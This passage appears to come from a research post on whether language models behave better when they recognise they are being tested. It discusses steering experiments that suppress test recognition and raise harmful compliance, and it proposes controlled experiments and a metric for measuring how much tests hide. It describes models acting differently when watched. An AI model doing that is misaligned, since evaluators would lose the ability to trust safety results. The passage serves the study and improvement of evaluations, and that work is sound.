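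Nayan and colleagues provide the clearest comparison with control vectors. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers and sent it 200 harmful requests. Steering changed the share of successful attacks by 7.5 percentage points, or 15 requests, while matched random vectors had no such effect. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a specific side effect on refusal remains possible, because the vector they tested may overlap with the refusal direction far more than random vectors do.

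Steering towards "deployment" made the model safer, and steering towards "evaluation" made it less safe. If the model behaved worse in deployment than on the benchmark, the opposite should have happened. Telling models in the prompt that the situation was real also made them safer on average. Across 35 models, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% with the original wording to 12.2% when the prompt called the situation real, and to 13.2% when it mentioned a grader. The paper's general claim that benchmark scores are an optimistic limit on safety doesn't follow from these results, though telling a model that a situation is real is not the same as real use.

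Evaluators could separate the two explanations by applying the same edit to tasks that the model already treats as real. In this invented example, the percentages are rates of bad behaviour:

| | Recognised tests | Tasks treated as real |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 10% |
| Recognition suppressed, if the test hid the behaviour | 10% | 10% |
| Recognition suppressed, if the edit changed the character | 10% | 18% |

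An evaluator who runs only the recognised tests sees a rise from 2% to 10% under either explanation. The second column distinguishes the explanations because the model takes those tasks for real, so there is little recognition to remove. This comparison requires an edit that changes the model's activations in both settings. Clamping a "test" feature to zero wouldn't work, since the feature would already be near zero on the real-looking tasks and the clamp would change little.

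Control vectors should also resemble the test vector more closely than random ones do. Good candidates are features that are equally active in the test scenarios but concern something else, such as office email, and vectors with the same overlap with the refusal direction. To check for a general loss of suspicion, evaluators could ask the steered model to pick out real scam messages. If steering has made it worse at this, its greater cooperation with misuse is only weak evidence that it had been behaving better because it thought it was being tested.

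The accounts of the Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 tests don't settle which explanation is right. The results are still a reason to distrust a very low rate of misbehaviour when a model recognises that it is being tested, but the rate under steering isn't an estimate of the rate in real use.

### Would a harmful trait show up in a test that the model recognises?

Existing experiments suggest that when a model has been steered towards callousness and is tested with the vector still in place, the shift can show even in an obvious test. Berg and Lulla told Llama 3.3 70B that it was filling in a personality questionnaire, and steering still made its answers more exploitative. Cao and colleagues' steered models gave harmful answers to requests from standard benchmarks. But neither experiment compared these answers with the same model's behaviour in tasks it treated as real, so the shift in use could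 be larger or smaller than in the tests.

An invented example shows how a test could miss a weaker steering vector. Suppose a model has an internal score that starts at 0, and it behaves callously when the score reaches 2. Steering adds 3 to the score, and recognising a test subtracts 2. The score is then 3 in use, where the model behaves callously, but only 1 in the test, where it behaves well. With a vector that adds 5, the score is 5 in use and 3 in the test, so the trait shows in both. On these assumptions, a test would catch strong steering but miss moderate steering that leaves answers fluent.

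How well a test predicts behavior in use probably also depends on the trait. Carelessness doesn't particularly involve trying to look good, but manipulative characters in stories and training texts often behave well in front of an examiner. Popa and colleagues found that most unsteered models gave less Machiavellian answers when applying for a job. A Machiavellian vector might widen the difference between those answers and the model's usual ones, although this is speculation.

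A direct experiment would need an open model that behaves differently in tests and in use to begin with. Researchers would run it with no steering, with a trait vector, and with comparison vectors that disrupt its predictions equally. Under each condition, it would do two matched sets of tasks, one recognisable as a test and one built from anonymised records of real use. A judge who doesn't know the condition would score its conduct. The quantity of interest is

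M = (U₁ − T₁) − (U₀ − T₀)

where U is the rate of harmful conduct in the real-looking tasks, T is the rate in the tests, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the trait vector. If M is zero, the tests show the whole shift. A positive M means that they hide part of it, and a negative M means that they exaggerate it.

For example, if both rates are 3% without steering, and steering raises them to 10% in tests and 20% in real-looking tasks, M is 10 percentage points. Detecting a difference this large with 80% power requires about 240 independent answers in each of the four groups. The comparison vectors would need their own groups.

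The researchers would also have to check whether the steered model still recognises the tests. If it doesn't, a small M would show only that steering had damaged recognition, not that the trait appears even when the model recognises a test. A probe's score could mislead them unless they corrected it for any overlap between the probe and the trait vector, so they should also ask the model whether the task is a test. Some specially trained models can report a steering vector, but that is a separate ability and wouldn't show whether they recognise tests.
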